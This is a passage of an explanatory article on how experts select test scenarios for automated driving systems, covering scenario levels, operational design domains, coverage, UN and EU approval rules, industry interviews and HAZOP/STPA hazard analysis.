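# Expert judgment in choosing the scenarios of an AI test suite

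## Scenarios, test suites and the choices left to experts

An automated driving system (ADS) is the software and hardware that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Parts of it, especially those that recognise objects in sensor data, usually learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Before such a system goes on the road, engineers run it through a test suite, which is a finite set of scenarios. Each scenario describes a course of events in which the system has to act, such as a car cutting in ahead of it on a motorway. Experts on traffic, vehicles and accidents decide much of what goes into the suite, so passing it is good evidence only if they choose well.

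The alternative to choosing scenarios is to drive a great deal and see what happens. Manufacturers do roughly that for driver-assistance systems, where a human stays in charge. For systems that replace the driver, the distances become impractical. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues, 2019) cites a calculation by Wachenfeld and Winner that a fleet would have to cover 6.62 billion test kilometres for a 50% chance of showing that the system is twice as good as a human driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would need about 150 years. Simulation is faster, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the number of scenarios a system must handle is virtually infinite, according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024). Developers therefore choose which scenarios to test.

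### From a sentence to a test run

Engineers describe the same scenario at different levels of detail. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed the three levels that most of the field now uses, because no single level suits every purpose. Experts discussing hazards need ordinary language, engineers writing technical requirements need quantities with limits, and a simulator needs an exact value for every quantity.

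A functional scenario describes the situation in words. For the cut-in, the description might be that the automated car drives in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway and a slower car moves from the left lane into the right lane just ahead of it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range. The numbers below are illustrative.

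| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 60 to 130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 40 to 120 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Gap when the lane change begins | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Sideways speed of the car cutting in | 0.3 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |

A logical scenario can also include conditions that link parameters. In this example, the car cutting in must be the slower of the two for our original sentence to remain true. If the parameters have ranges V₁ to Vₙ, the logical scenario is the space V₁ × … × Vₙ, minus any points that break a condition, and a concrete scenario is a single point in that space.

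With the values in the right-hand column, the automated car closes in on the other car at 25 km/h, or about 6.9 metres per second, and would cover the 20-metre gap in 2.9 seconds. This is the time to collision, a common measure of criticality, or how close a scenario comes to harm. The other car needs 3.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, so the two will collide before the lane change is over unless one of them brakes or steers away. The scenario becomes a test case once engineers add a pass criterion, such as a time to collision that never drops below one second.

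The ranges are continuous, so a single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones until somebody picks a step size. The cut-in scenario in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) had only two parameters, the gap and the difference in speed, and produced 3,420 concrete scenarios, of which the method marked 342 as critical. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) used four parameters and produced 60,480. Halving every step in a four-parameter grid multiplies the count by about sixteen, which would bring the 2025 total close to a million for one type of scenario in one kind of weather.

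Practitioners have used these terms more loosely than their definitions allow. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) documents this looser use and formally defines a further level, the abstract scenario, which sits between the functional and the logical scenario and uses formal logic to describe relations between road users.

### The operational design domain, coverage and completeness

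A driving system only has to work within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, for which its maker intends it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems for motorways, shows how the ODD determines which scenarios are in scope. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021), the original rules allowed the system to operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier, at up to 60 km/h. Our cut-in at 110 km/h was therefore out of scope. *UN R157* (2022), an amendment by WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, raised the limit to 130 km/h, so the same cut-in is an ordinary event for a system that uses the new limit.

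Coverage and completeness both describe how well a suite fits its domain, and they are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the suite includes. Completeness is whether that set contains every situation that matters. Running all 3,420 cut-ins of the two-parameter grid gives 100% coverage of that grid, but it does not test a motorcycle cutting in, a cut-in on a wet road or a lorry losing its load.

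Coverage is easier to measure than completeness. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) applied its measures to more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, all from recordings of German motorways, and showed that coverage can reach 100% under certain conditions. It left the measurement of completeness to future research. If someone notices that motorcycles are missing from the defined set and adds them, the set becomes more complete, but the existing suite's coverage falls. A high coverage figure on its own may therefore mean thorough testing or a short list of things to cover.

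### Known and unknown scenarios

Safety engineers have a standard vocabulary for what completeness leaves open. It comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which deals with harm that arises even though nothing in the vehicle is broken, because the specification has a gap or the system doesn't perform well enough. An example would be a camera that works as designed but fails to pick out a white van against a bright sky.

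The standard classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are safe or hazardous. A cut-in at 20 metres that the system has repeatedly handled in tests is known and safe. If engineers have seen the system brake too late for a cut-in at 8 metres, that scenario is known and hazardous, and they can improve the system or restrict its domain. Some scenarios that nobody thought of are also safe. The main concern is the remaining group, unknown and hazardous scenarios, which a draft of the standard labels "Area 3". The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios, each with its own evaluation of the remaining risk. A second edition was at the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's project entry.

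Nobody can list the scenarios in the unknown hazardous group, since listing one makes it known. The group also changes over time. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that a set of scenario classes can be complete when experts draw it up and incomplete by the time the car is on sale. New kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers may start to behave differently around automated cars.

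### Where experts decide

Between a design domain and a finished suite, people with domain knowledge make at least six kinds of decision. For the cut-in they look like this:

1. Which dimensions describe the world. Are two speeds and a gap enough, or do rain, low sun and the colour of the other car belong in the description?
2. Which hazards count. Is the danger only a collision with the car cutting in, or also braking so hard that the driver behind can't stop?
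3. Which scenario types enter. Does the suite have cut-ins by cars only, or by motorcycles and by lorries with trailers?
4. Which parameter ranges apply. How short a gap is still something a driver might really try?
5. Which scenarios to drop, as impossible, too rare, redundant or beyond anyone's power to avoid.
6. When to stop looking for more.

The survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used scheme that groups the dimensions of a scenario into six layers: the road, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, objects such as cars and animals, the environment including weather and light, and digital information such as available networks. The scheme is a good reminder of where to look, but it doesn't specify what to put in each layer. The survey also found that methods for generating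 scenarios mostly vary the fourth layer, through the movements of road users.

De Gelder and Op den Camp measured how much such a choice matters. They note that UN Regulation 157 sets the parameters of its cut-in scenario "without further explanation", which is also common in research. They took 362 real cut-ins from motorway recordings, started each at ten different following distances, and ran the resulting 3,620 simulations with four driver models. Then they repeated the runs with each cut-in reduced to a few parameters and compared the failures. Adding the acceleration of the car cutting in brought the results closer to those for the recorded movements. Treating the lane change as instantaneous mostly made the results much less accurate, because the simulated driver had less time to react and the test showed dangers that the original didn't contain. In scenarios where the car ahead brakes,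 the error tended to go the other way. With the regulation's parameters, many failures that occurred with the recorded movements disappeared, which is the worse error for a safety test. The driver models are far simpler than a real ADS, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it is hard to see why a more complicated system would be less sensitive to what the description leaves out.

People mostly analyze hazards by discussing them. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer wrote in 2018 that experts analyze hazardous scenarios in natural language, and that their level of detail varies with their field. In 2019, Menzel and colleagues warned that when several people turn the same sentence into parameters, nothing guarantees that they interpret it the same way.

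Testers cannot avoid dropping some scenarios, and Neurohr and colleagues ask for an explicit argument whenever a whole class is dropped. They are also wary of scenarios being dropped unnoticed. Any step size leaves untested values between the tested points. Testers who choose values by how often they occur in traffic assume that common scenarios matter more for safety, and they can leave out a rare combination with a critical outcome before anyone has examined it.

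DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, acknowledges that there is no rule for when to stop adding scenarios. General methods for generating scenarios can't verify that no reasonably foreseeable scenario is missing, and responding safely to every scenario on a finite list doesn't demonstrate safety. At a seminar the ministry held in September 2024, specialists wrote down their own scenarios, including some that were missing from the existing lists.

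### Judgment in recorded data

Neurohr and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that data-driven selection, which extracts scenarios from recorded driving, shifts expert judgment to other decisions rather than removing it. Someone still has to decide where to record, argue that those places represent the design domain, and choose which objects and relations to observe and with which sensors. The approach also assumes that everything that matters shows up in the data.

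The cut-in studies use the highD dataset, for which a drone filmed more than 16 hours of motorway traffic and about 110,000 vehicles at six sites around Cologne in 2017 and 2018. Tenbrock and colleagues searched it for scenarios that fit UN Regulation 157. They found no crashes or crossing pedestrians and almost no stationary vehicles. Most of the traffic moved at 100 to 130 km/h, but the regulation then applied only up to 60 km/h, so they kept only cases in which the following car started below 70 km/h. That left 136 cut-ins and 38 cases of a leading car braking. The hardest braking among those 38 was 3.3 m/s², while the regulation specifies 6 m/s². De Gelder and Op den Camp found 362 cut-ins in the same recordings because they filtered for short following distances and a slower car cutting in, not for low speed. Both filters make sense for their purpose, but choosing them took expert judgment,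 which the data might seem to make unnecessary.

Recordings and expert lists still have different strengths. Recordings show how often things happen and how people really drive, which experts can only guess at. But Menzel and colleagues observe that a collection of encountered scenarios doesn't show how much of the design domain the test vehicle has met. Experts can reason about situations that nobody has recorded. According to Neurohr and colleagues, though, people can't work through all the ways in which conditions combine, and systematic methods narrow the gap between what people identify and what is relevant but can't guarantee closing it.

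### Failures outside human categories

Learned systems make scenarios harder to choose. Any selection uses tested scenarios to stand in for untested ones, which works only if the system responds similarly to similar scenarios. A learned recognition system may not, because a minor change in the input can flip its classification. Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, studied testing such a network on a grid of parameter values and interpolating between them. Schütt and colleagues report from that study that finer steps reduced the error only down to a certain step size. The conditions that cause a failure can also be ones that no traffic expert would group together. *Scenic* (2020), which presents a programming language for describing scenes, traced one car detector's failure to the model of the car, its closeness to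 the camera and the angle of view. Even the ranking of scenarios from easy to hard may not hold for a learned system. DGITM proposes that a manufacturer show a safe response to the most severe scenarios in a family and infer that the milder ones are safe too, as most people would for a human driver. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, generated motorway cut-ins at several levels of risk. In the most severe one, a car swerved out of the blind spot into the automated vehicle, and no system could have reacted in time. In a milder one, a car crept slightly over the lane line and stopped, and Interfuser, a system that learned to drive directly from sensor data, ran into it.

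## How scenario lists for automated driving are drawn up

Where UN or EU vehicle rules apply, a manufacturer needs government approval before selling a new type of vehicle. Three groups therefore shape the list of scenarios. Experts from governments and industry negotiate a short list that applies to all manufacturers. The manufacturer's engineers add scenarios that suit their own system and the conditions it is designed to operate in. The approval authority, or a test house working for it, then picks exact values for the official tests, and the test house signs a report on the results.

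### Three scenarios and two simulated drivers

UN Regulation 157, on motorway lane keeping, has one of the shortest lists. An annex to the amended text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) lists three critical scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and exposes an obstacle (a cut-out), or the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. Each scenario has parameters such as speeds and distances, and testers can add other parameters, including road friction, curvature and lighting.

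The drafters also had to separate collisions that the system must avoid from those that nobody could. They did it by simulating a "competent and careful human driver". If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the scenario is preventable and the system has to avoid it too. The annex offers two versions of this driver:

- The first driver brakes late and hard. It notices a cut-in once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².
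- The second driver anticipates. It compares the gap with the distance both cars would need to stop, starts braking 0.75 seconds after it detects a risk, and brakes at up to 4 m/s² unless the situation becomes critical, when it can go up to 6 m/s².

The EU has its own rule for cut-ins in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles and is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The time to collision at the moment the other vehicle is 30 centimetres inside the lane decides the matter. The system must avoid a crash if that time is above

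v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β the hardest braking the vehicle can use, ρ the time it needs to start braking and τ the time it needs to reach full braking. For most vehicles β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. If passengers are standing or unbelted, β drops to 2.4 m/s² and τ to 0.12 seconds.

These rules can give different results for the same event. Suppose the gap in the previous section's cut-in is 15 metres instead of 20, with the automated car still travelling at 110 km/h and the other car still travelling at 85 km/h and moving sideways at 1 m/s. Suppose also that the road is dry and that both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide.

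| Rule | Result for the 15-metre cut-in | Must the system avoid a crash? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, first driver | 4.4 m left when braking starts, 5.1 m needed | No |
| UN Regulation 157, second driver | 9.8 m left when braking starts, 7.1 m needed | Yes |
| EU formula, passengers seated and belted | Time to collision 1.0 s, threshold 0.8 s | Yes |
| EU formula, passengers standing | Time to collision 1.0 s, threshold 1.6 s | No |

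The four rows describe the same traffic and differ only in the experts' assumptions about drivers, brakes and passengers. A manufacturer can use either of the UN's simulated drivers as guidance, and that choice determines whether the system can fail this cut-in test. However, the drafters expected automated systems to avoid some of the crashes that a careful human couldn't.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an index of drafting papers on a website that tracks vehicle rules, gives a fair idea of who these experts were. In January 2020, France and Germany submitted draft test protocols and a matrix of tests. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, contributed a speed profile for tests in which the system follows another car. Japan proposed thresholds for the cut-in test on 23 January. The next day's papers include a draft annex on test procedures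 from OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, which represents their suppliers. In February, Germany submitted a paper on the motivation for the cut-in requirements, and two days later OICA submitted one on the criteria for avoiding a cut-in collision. The proposal for the UN forum WP.29 is dated 20 April.

Regulators wrote the list together with companies that would later have to pass the tests. This isn't necessarily a defect, since many of the people who know how these systems fail work for those companies. But the titles of the papers show only who took part, and not whose arguments were accepted. The only reason in the annex for including the three scenarios is that each has versions in which the vehicle may be unable to avoid a collision. The same is true of a lorry dropping its load or a car coming the wrong way, and the annex contains no argument for limiting the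 list to three.

A 2020 proposal to amend the regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2020) summarises, set less demanding requirements for an additional list of scenarios. For each scenario, the manufacturer would explain either why its system will never have to handle it or how the system would behave. A good enough argument about the design domain could therefore replace a test.

### A minimum list and a duty to extend it

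The EU regulation starts with a longer list than Regulation 157 does. The list covers lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, motorway entries and exits, toll stations and automated parking, where these are relevant to the system's design domain. Manufacturers can depart from the listed parameters if they document their assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. They must also generate their own scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and document their method.

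The regulation allows both expert-driven and data-driven selection for this, and an appendix outlines how to proceed for ordinary driving:

1. Engineers list what is in the design domain, including roads, weather and other road users.
2. They attach events to each kind of object. A cyclist can ride in the lane, ride on the pavement or cross the road.
3. They decide how the system should respond. For a cyclist in the lane, it should yield and follow.
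4. They combine objects, events and conditions into functional and logical scenarios.
5. They choose parameter values and provide evidence for them, for example from accident research or recorded driving.

Engineers then create emergency scenarios by either pushing the parameters of ordinary scenarios to extreme values or using a standard method of hazard analysis. In a third category of scenarios, part of the system fails.

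A worked example in the appendix lists ten events for vehicles but only one for debris, an object lying still in the lane. The lorry losing its load is also missing, unless an engineer counts the load among "other dynamic objects", where the example is a shopping cart. The table is only an illustration, but it shows where the procedure depends on the people using it. Steps 3 to 5 are fairly mechanical once the objects and events are listed, and they don't recover an event that everyone forgot in step 2.

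According to the appendix, the parameter values in step 5 should cover what is reasonably foreseeable, not just what databases already contain. For example, an engineer who relied only on the braking cases that Tenbrock and colleagues found in motorway recordings would have tested the system on leading cars that brake about half as hard as UN Regulation 157 specifies.

French officials found gaps in the European list. According to *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French transport ministry document, the EU scenarios mostly involve two actors, the automated vehicle and one other road user who causes the danger. The document adds vehicles that hide another road user from view or block the automated vehicle's intended manoeuvre.

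### From the list to a signature

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer declares the limits of its system, and the approval authority then defines test combinations of speeds, targets, lane curvature and other parameters within those limits. The authority can also request additional scenarios from the design domain. It must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, because simulation alone isn't enough for approval.

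For the cut-in, the minimum includes different distances and closing speeds, with some crashes that the system can avoid and some that it can't. The car cutting in drives at a constant speed in some tests and accelerates or decelerates in others. The tests should also use a motorcycle and a bicycle, but only if standardised dummies exist that make this safe, so a scenario can be left out for lack of equipment even if it is dangerous on the road.

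The tests the authority chooses must provide "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences". The regulation sets no number for sufficient coverage, and one would be hard to set because the parameters are continuous. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must convince the authority by other means that the vehicle stays under safe control. The assessors must be competent in the ISO standards for functional safety and for hazards that arise without a fault, but they still have to judge what is sufficient.

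The test house records these decisions in a report. The template has the heading "Rationale for the selection of test scenarios" twice, once for tests of the working system and once for tests with a fault in it. The selected scenarios and the results follow each rationale, and the report ends with a signature. The template gives no guidance on what makes a good rationale, so either a detailed argument about the design domain or a sentence about experience would fit the form.

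The manufacturer can keep its supporting analysis, which covers how it identified and selected its scenarios, confidential and on its own premises. Inspectors can read the analysis there, and the company must keep it for ten years after production ends. This confidentiality is probably part of the reason outsiders know more about official lists than about the much longer ones that companies use.

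The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) contains the newest European list of test scenarios. The list covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. The regulation also lifted the EU's limit of 1,500 vehicles per type per year for this use. The manufacturer selects the scenarios relevant to its design domain, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios. Several tests depend heavily on the definition of the "smallest relevant object". Testers place this object in up to eight positions on the car's path, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the car has to stop.

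The manufacturer specifies the object used in the basic test, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". If a system can't detect a crawling toddler, the basic test doesn't include one. An alert authority would notice this and could add a smaller object or refuse to accept the design domain, but nothing in the list would prompt it to do so.

### The global rules of 2026

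In June 2026, the UN moved further from fixed lists. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29 adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June. WP.29 held two votes on identical rules because countries belong to different treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the parties voting under a 1958 agreement were unanimous, and a vehicle made in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement that doesn't include this mutual recognition. The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules expects them to enter into force in January 2027.

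For the 1958 group, the text will be UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) record of the final edits. The 1998 group has a global technical regulation instead. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start bringing some or all of that regulation into national law, or to notify WP.29 of why it can't.

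In March 2026 the co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts of the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. However, a drafting paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* concerns an annex titled "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". Judging by the title, the drafters wanted manufacturers to use the design domain to identify the scenarios they need.

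The UN's draft regulation builds on an earlier framework document and set of guidelines, both listed in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The UN's New Assessment/Test Method had already combined a catalogue of scenarios with simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after sale. No single part has to cover everything, so a scenario missing from the catalogue might still turn up on the road or in an incident report. The weakness is that members of the public may then encounter the scenario before the engineers do.

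The flexible approach also leaves manufacturers to decide what a competent and careful driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks them to explain how they determine and apply this standard, without presuming that any one approach is better. As the 15-metre cut-in showed, two reasonable answers can classify the same scenario differently. The guidance was still a draft in spring 2026, and restructuring was expected before the working party's September session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

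Cooperation on the scenarios themselves is only beginning. A new UN task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026. Countries and organisations are invited to present their own work on scenarios, according to the agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. In July 2026, China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. Its delegate had told the UN working party in January that the national rules would follow the global draft but with more detailed provisions.

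Systems that assist a driver, who remains in control, fall outside these rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers them and has its own chapters on validating the system and monitoring it in use.

ISO publishes several standards for manufacturers that want a method rather than a list of scenarios. ISO 34501 provides a vocabulary for test scenarios, ISO 34502 a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, and ISO 34503 a way to describe design domains (ISO, 2023). ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. Such standards help engineers in different companies describe and process scenarios in the same way, though it is easier to agree on the format of a list than on its contents.

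### How one developer chose

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published how it selects scenarios for one kind of test. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes tests in which another road user causes the danger and the Waymo vehicle has to respond. The company draws these scenarios from human crash data, its own test driving, and experts' knowledge of the product and the conditions it is designed to drive in. It runs the tests in simulation, partly reconstructed from sensor recordings, and compares the system with a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the conflict.

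The three sources partly compensate for each other's gaps. Crash data contain events too rare for a test fleet to encounter, but they come from human drivers, who make different mistakes from a computer. The company's own driving data show which situations its system handles badly. Experts can add situations that neither source contains, such as encounters with trams when the service expands to a city that has them.

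Kusano and colleagues argue that repeated searching, together with more than ten years of road testing, makes the database converge on a representative set of scenarios for a given design domain. Convergence would mean that the sources have mostly stopped producing new kinds of scenario. That is good evidence that the database covers what those sources can reveal, but weaker evidence that it is complete, since all three could miss the same thing. The argument also comes from the company's own 2022 account of its process, and few competitors have published anything as detailed.

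### What practitioners report

Two interview studies give a less official view. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) draws on ten interviews with 13 people from four vehicle manufacturers and three IT firms in Sweden. The researchers began with people they knew or could easily reach, asked them for further names, and then approached others for their particular expertise. Nine of the 13 had worked for more than ten years, though not always on automated driving. To avoid confidentiality problems, the researchers asked for general views rather than details of anyone's projects.

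Interviews showed that no single way of identifying critical scenarios was good enough and that companies did little to explore different methods together. Interviewees also had trouble with the concept of a critical scenario, because definitions were inadequate and assessment criteria were hard to set. Engineers who disagree about what "critical" means will pick different scenarios even when they know the same things about traffic.

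Song and colleagues summarise an earlier, larger study by Lou and colleagues, whose ten interviews and 100 survey responses support the same conclusion. One of the four needs the study identified was help in finding possible corner cases and unexpected driving scenarios.

For the second interview study, *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, for about an hour each. Seven were contacts of the research team, and the other two came from companies the team approached. Public calls on social media and requests for referrals produced no participants. Four of the nine had only two to four years' experience with automated driving.

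The participants said scenario lists drew on regulations and standards, expert knowledge, recorded driving and synthetic generation. The function under test largely determined which scenarios engineers used. One participant said official certification scenarios set a minimum level of performance and human driving set a higher benchmark. Companies kept adding scenarios from road data, but participants reported no established method for deciding when coverage was sufficient or generated scenarios were realistic enough.

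The participants use several criteria at once to decide when to stop testing. One compared results with requirements fixed before the tests began, and two used measures of performance and coverage. Two looked for a kind of saturation, in which the system's behaviour stays consistent with expectations as the kilometres add up. Two, a system analyst in Sweden and a chief engineer in China, said that they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. The analyst also used measures, so people can combine the two, using judgment when the measures don't settle the question.

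A sample of nine people, most of whom the researchers already knew, can't show how common any of this is. The two studies also share a lead author and draw partly on Swedish industry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be. But a method for deciding when coverage is sufficient would be valuable to all of these companies, so if a widely accepted one existed, one of the nine would probably have mentioned it, unless commercial secrecy prevented them.

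### Liability, time and cost

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its life, even after the authority accepts the remaining risk as low enough for the vehicle to enter service. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to test well beyond the official list and to keep on file an argument for whatever it leaves out. One participant in the 2026 interviews builds such arguments in a formal notation and found that they still leave open how safe is safe enough, which may be partly a legal and ethical question.

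Time and money influence the choice more directly. Two participants told Song and colleagues that physical tests are expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous, so companies run scenarios in simulation where they can. A simulator can reproduce the speeds and distances of a cut-in quite well, but low sun, shadows and reflections are expensive or difficult to reproduce faithfully, and these matter most to the learned parts of the system that recognise objects. If engineers choose scenarios by what they can simulate cheaply, they will tend to leave out the ones that test recognition hardest. Failed certification tests also take extra time, because the company may have to repeat or reschedule them.

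A system tester and a product engineer, both at large Chinese manufacturers, said that tight development schedules and equipment shortages can restrict coverage or force a team to accept limitations that its experts have already identified.

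## Deriving scenarios from hazard analysis

The EU regulation lets engineers create emergency scenarios with a standard method of hazard analysis, a structured procedure for finding how a system could cause harm. According to the University of York, the two most common methods for automated driving are the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). A HAZOP team considers how a function could deviate from what its designers intended. Analysts using STPA look for commands that would be dangerous in some situations and work out why the system might give them. People still have to turn the results of either method into something they can test.

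Suppose an automated car is driving through a town at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its lane 25 metres ahead and stays there. If the car brakes at once at 6 m/s², it stops after about 16 metres. These numbers and the scenarios built on them below are illustrative.

### HAZOP: guide words applied to a function

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks* traces it to a three-person team that met regularly over several months at Imperial Chemical Industries in 1963. The method originally dealt with materials flowing through a plant. A HAZOP team works through the engineering drawings and applies a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to each flow. For "no flow", they ask what could block the pipe and what would happen if it did.

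For a driving function, the team can proceed like this:

1. They state the intention, here to brake early and hard enough to stop before reaching the pedestrian.
2. They combine the intention with each guide word to get a deviation, and drop combinations that make no sense.
3. They work out what each deviation would do on the road.
4. They look for causes, inside the system or around it.
5. They write a scenario in which such a cause is present and the deviation would do harm.

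| Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The car doesn't brake | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h | A pedestrian in dark clothes crosses an unlit road |
| Late | Braking starts one second late | Hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h | A child runs out between two parked vans |
| Less | The car brakes at 3 m/s² | Hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h | A pedestrian crosses where wet leaves cover the road |
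| Short | The car releases the brakes after one second | Hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h | A cyclist passes in front of the pedestrian and hides her for a moment |
| More | The car brakes much harder than it needs to | The vehicle behind hits the car | A pedestrian crosses far ahead while a van follows closely |
| Early | The car brakes before anyone enters the lane | The vehicle behind hits the car | A pedestrian walks briskly to the kerb, then stops |
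| Other than | The car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian | The vehicle behind hits the car | A bus ahead has a life-size picture of a person on its back |

The impact speeds come from v² = v₀² − 2ad, where v₀ is the speed when braking starts, a the deceleration and d the distance left. For the "short" row, the car keeps the speed it has when it releases the brakes.

Each row contains a functional scenario, to which engineers can add parameter ranges and then exact values. The "more", "early" and "other than" rows show why the method is useful, since someone thinking about pedestrian safety might easily forget the van behind. The scenarios also depend on the list of guide words. A team that added "locked" would also get a scenario in which the car remains stopped in the middle of the road after the pedestrian has gone.

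Filling in the second and third columns is almost mechanical, but filling in the last takes judgment. Braking could start late because of parked vans, low sun, a raincoat with an odd outline or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and the word "late" doesn't suggest any of these in particular.

### STPA: from losses to loss scenarios

In STPA, analysts treat safety as a control problem rather than one of broken parts, because a system can cause an accident even when every component works as designed. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequence of steps that leads from accidents to safety requirements. For the pedestrian, the steps might go as follows.

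**Losses and hazards.** The loss is death or injury to the pedestrian, the passengers or someone in another vehicle. One hazard that could lead to it is that the car is heading towards a pedestrian and is too close to stop in time.

The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of which components send commands and which send information back. In a car, for example, perception software gives the planning software a list of nearby objects. The planner sends a braking request to the brake controller, which applies the brakes, and wheel sensors send the car's speed to the planner. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar diagram for a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. That diagram has separate controllers for the brakes and the engine, so the analysts can ask what happens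 if one slows the car while the other speeds it up.

**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, which give four results for the braking request:

- The planner doesn't request braking although a pedestrian is in the lane.
- The planner requests hard braking when the lane is clear and a van is close behind.
- The planner requests braking only when the remaining distance is already too short.
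- The planner ends the request while the pedestrian is still in the lane.

The analysts next write **loss scenarios**, which explain why the planner might do any of this. It might end the braking request too soon because the perception software loses track of the pedestrian when the cyclist rides past. The planner then receives data showing an empty road and releases the brakes, as its designers intended. Or the wheels might lock on ice, so the sensors report a speed of zero while the car is still sliding. The first explanation leads to the same test as the "short" row of the HAZOP table, and the second leads to a new test at an icy pedestrian crossing.

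The four kinds of unsafe action closely resemble guide words. The main addition is the control diagram, which draws attention to wrong or missing feedback and to conflicting commands.

But a diagram of the car in operation leaves out some causes of failure in learned systems. Qi and colleagues point out that a machine-learning failure can originate in data collection, training or model design, so they extend the diagram to the development process. Analysts might then ask how many wheelchair users appeared in the training data, and add a scenario in which a wheelchair user crosses the road.

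Their survey of 31 papers on STPA and learning systems also found that most derive safety requirements, but only four list test cases among their results. A requirement such as "the planner must not release the brakes while a pedestrian is in the lane" is useful, but a tester must still choose the pedestrian, the street and the weather.

### Adding triggering conditions

A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun, that makes a system without any fault behave dangerously. Zhu's (2025) doctoral thesis at TU Dortmund, *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, written in collaboration with Volkswagen, presents a method for finding triggering conditions that arise outside the vehicle. Zhu considered using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) but saw two drawbacks. It gives analysts little guidance on how detailed the control diagram should be and no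 structure for tracing an unsafe command to its causes. A car could fail to request braking in countless situations, so experts end up brainstorming an arbitrary few.

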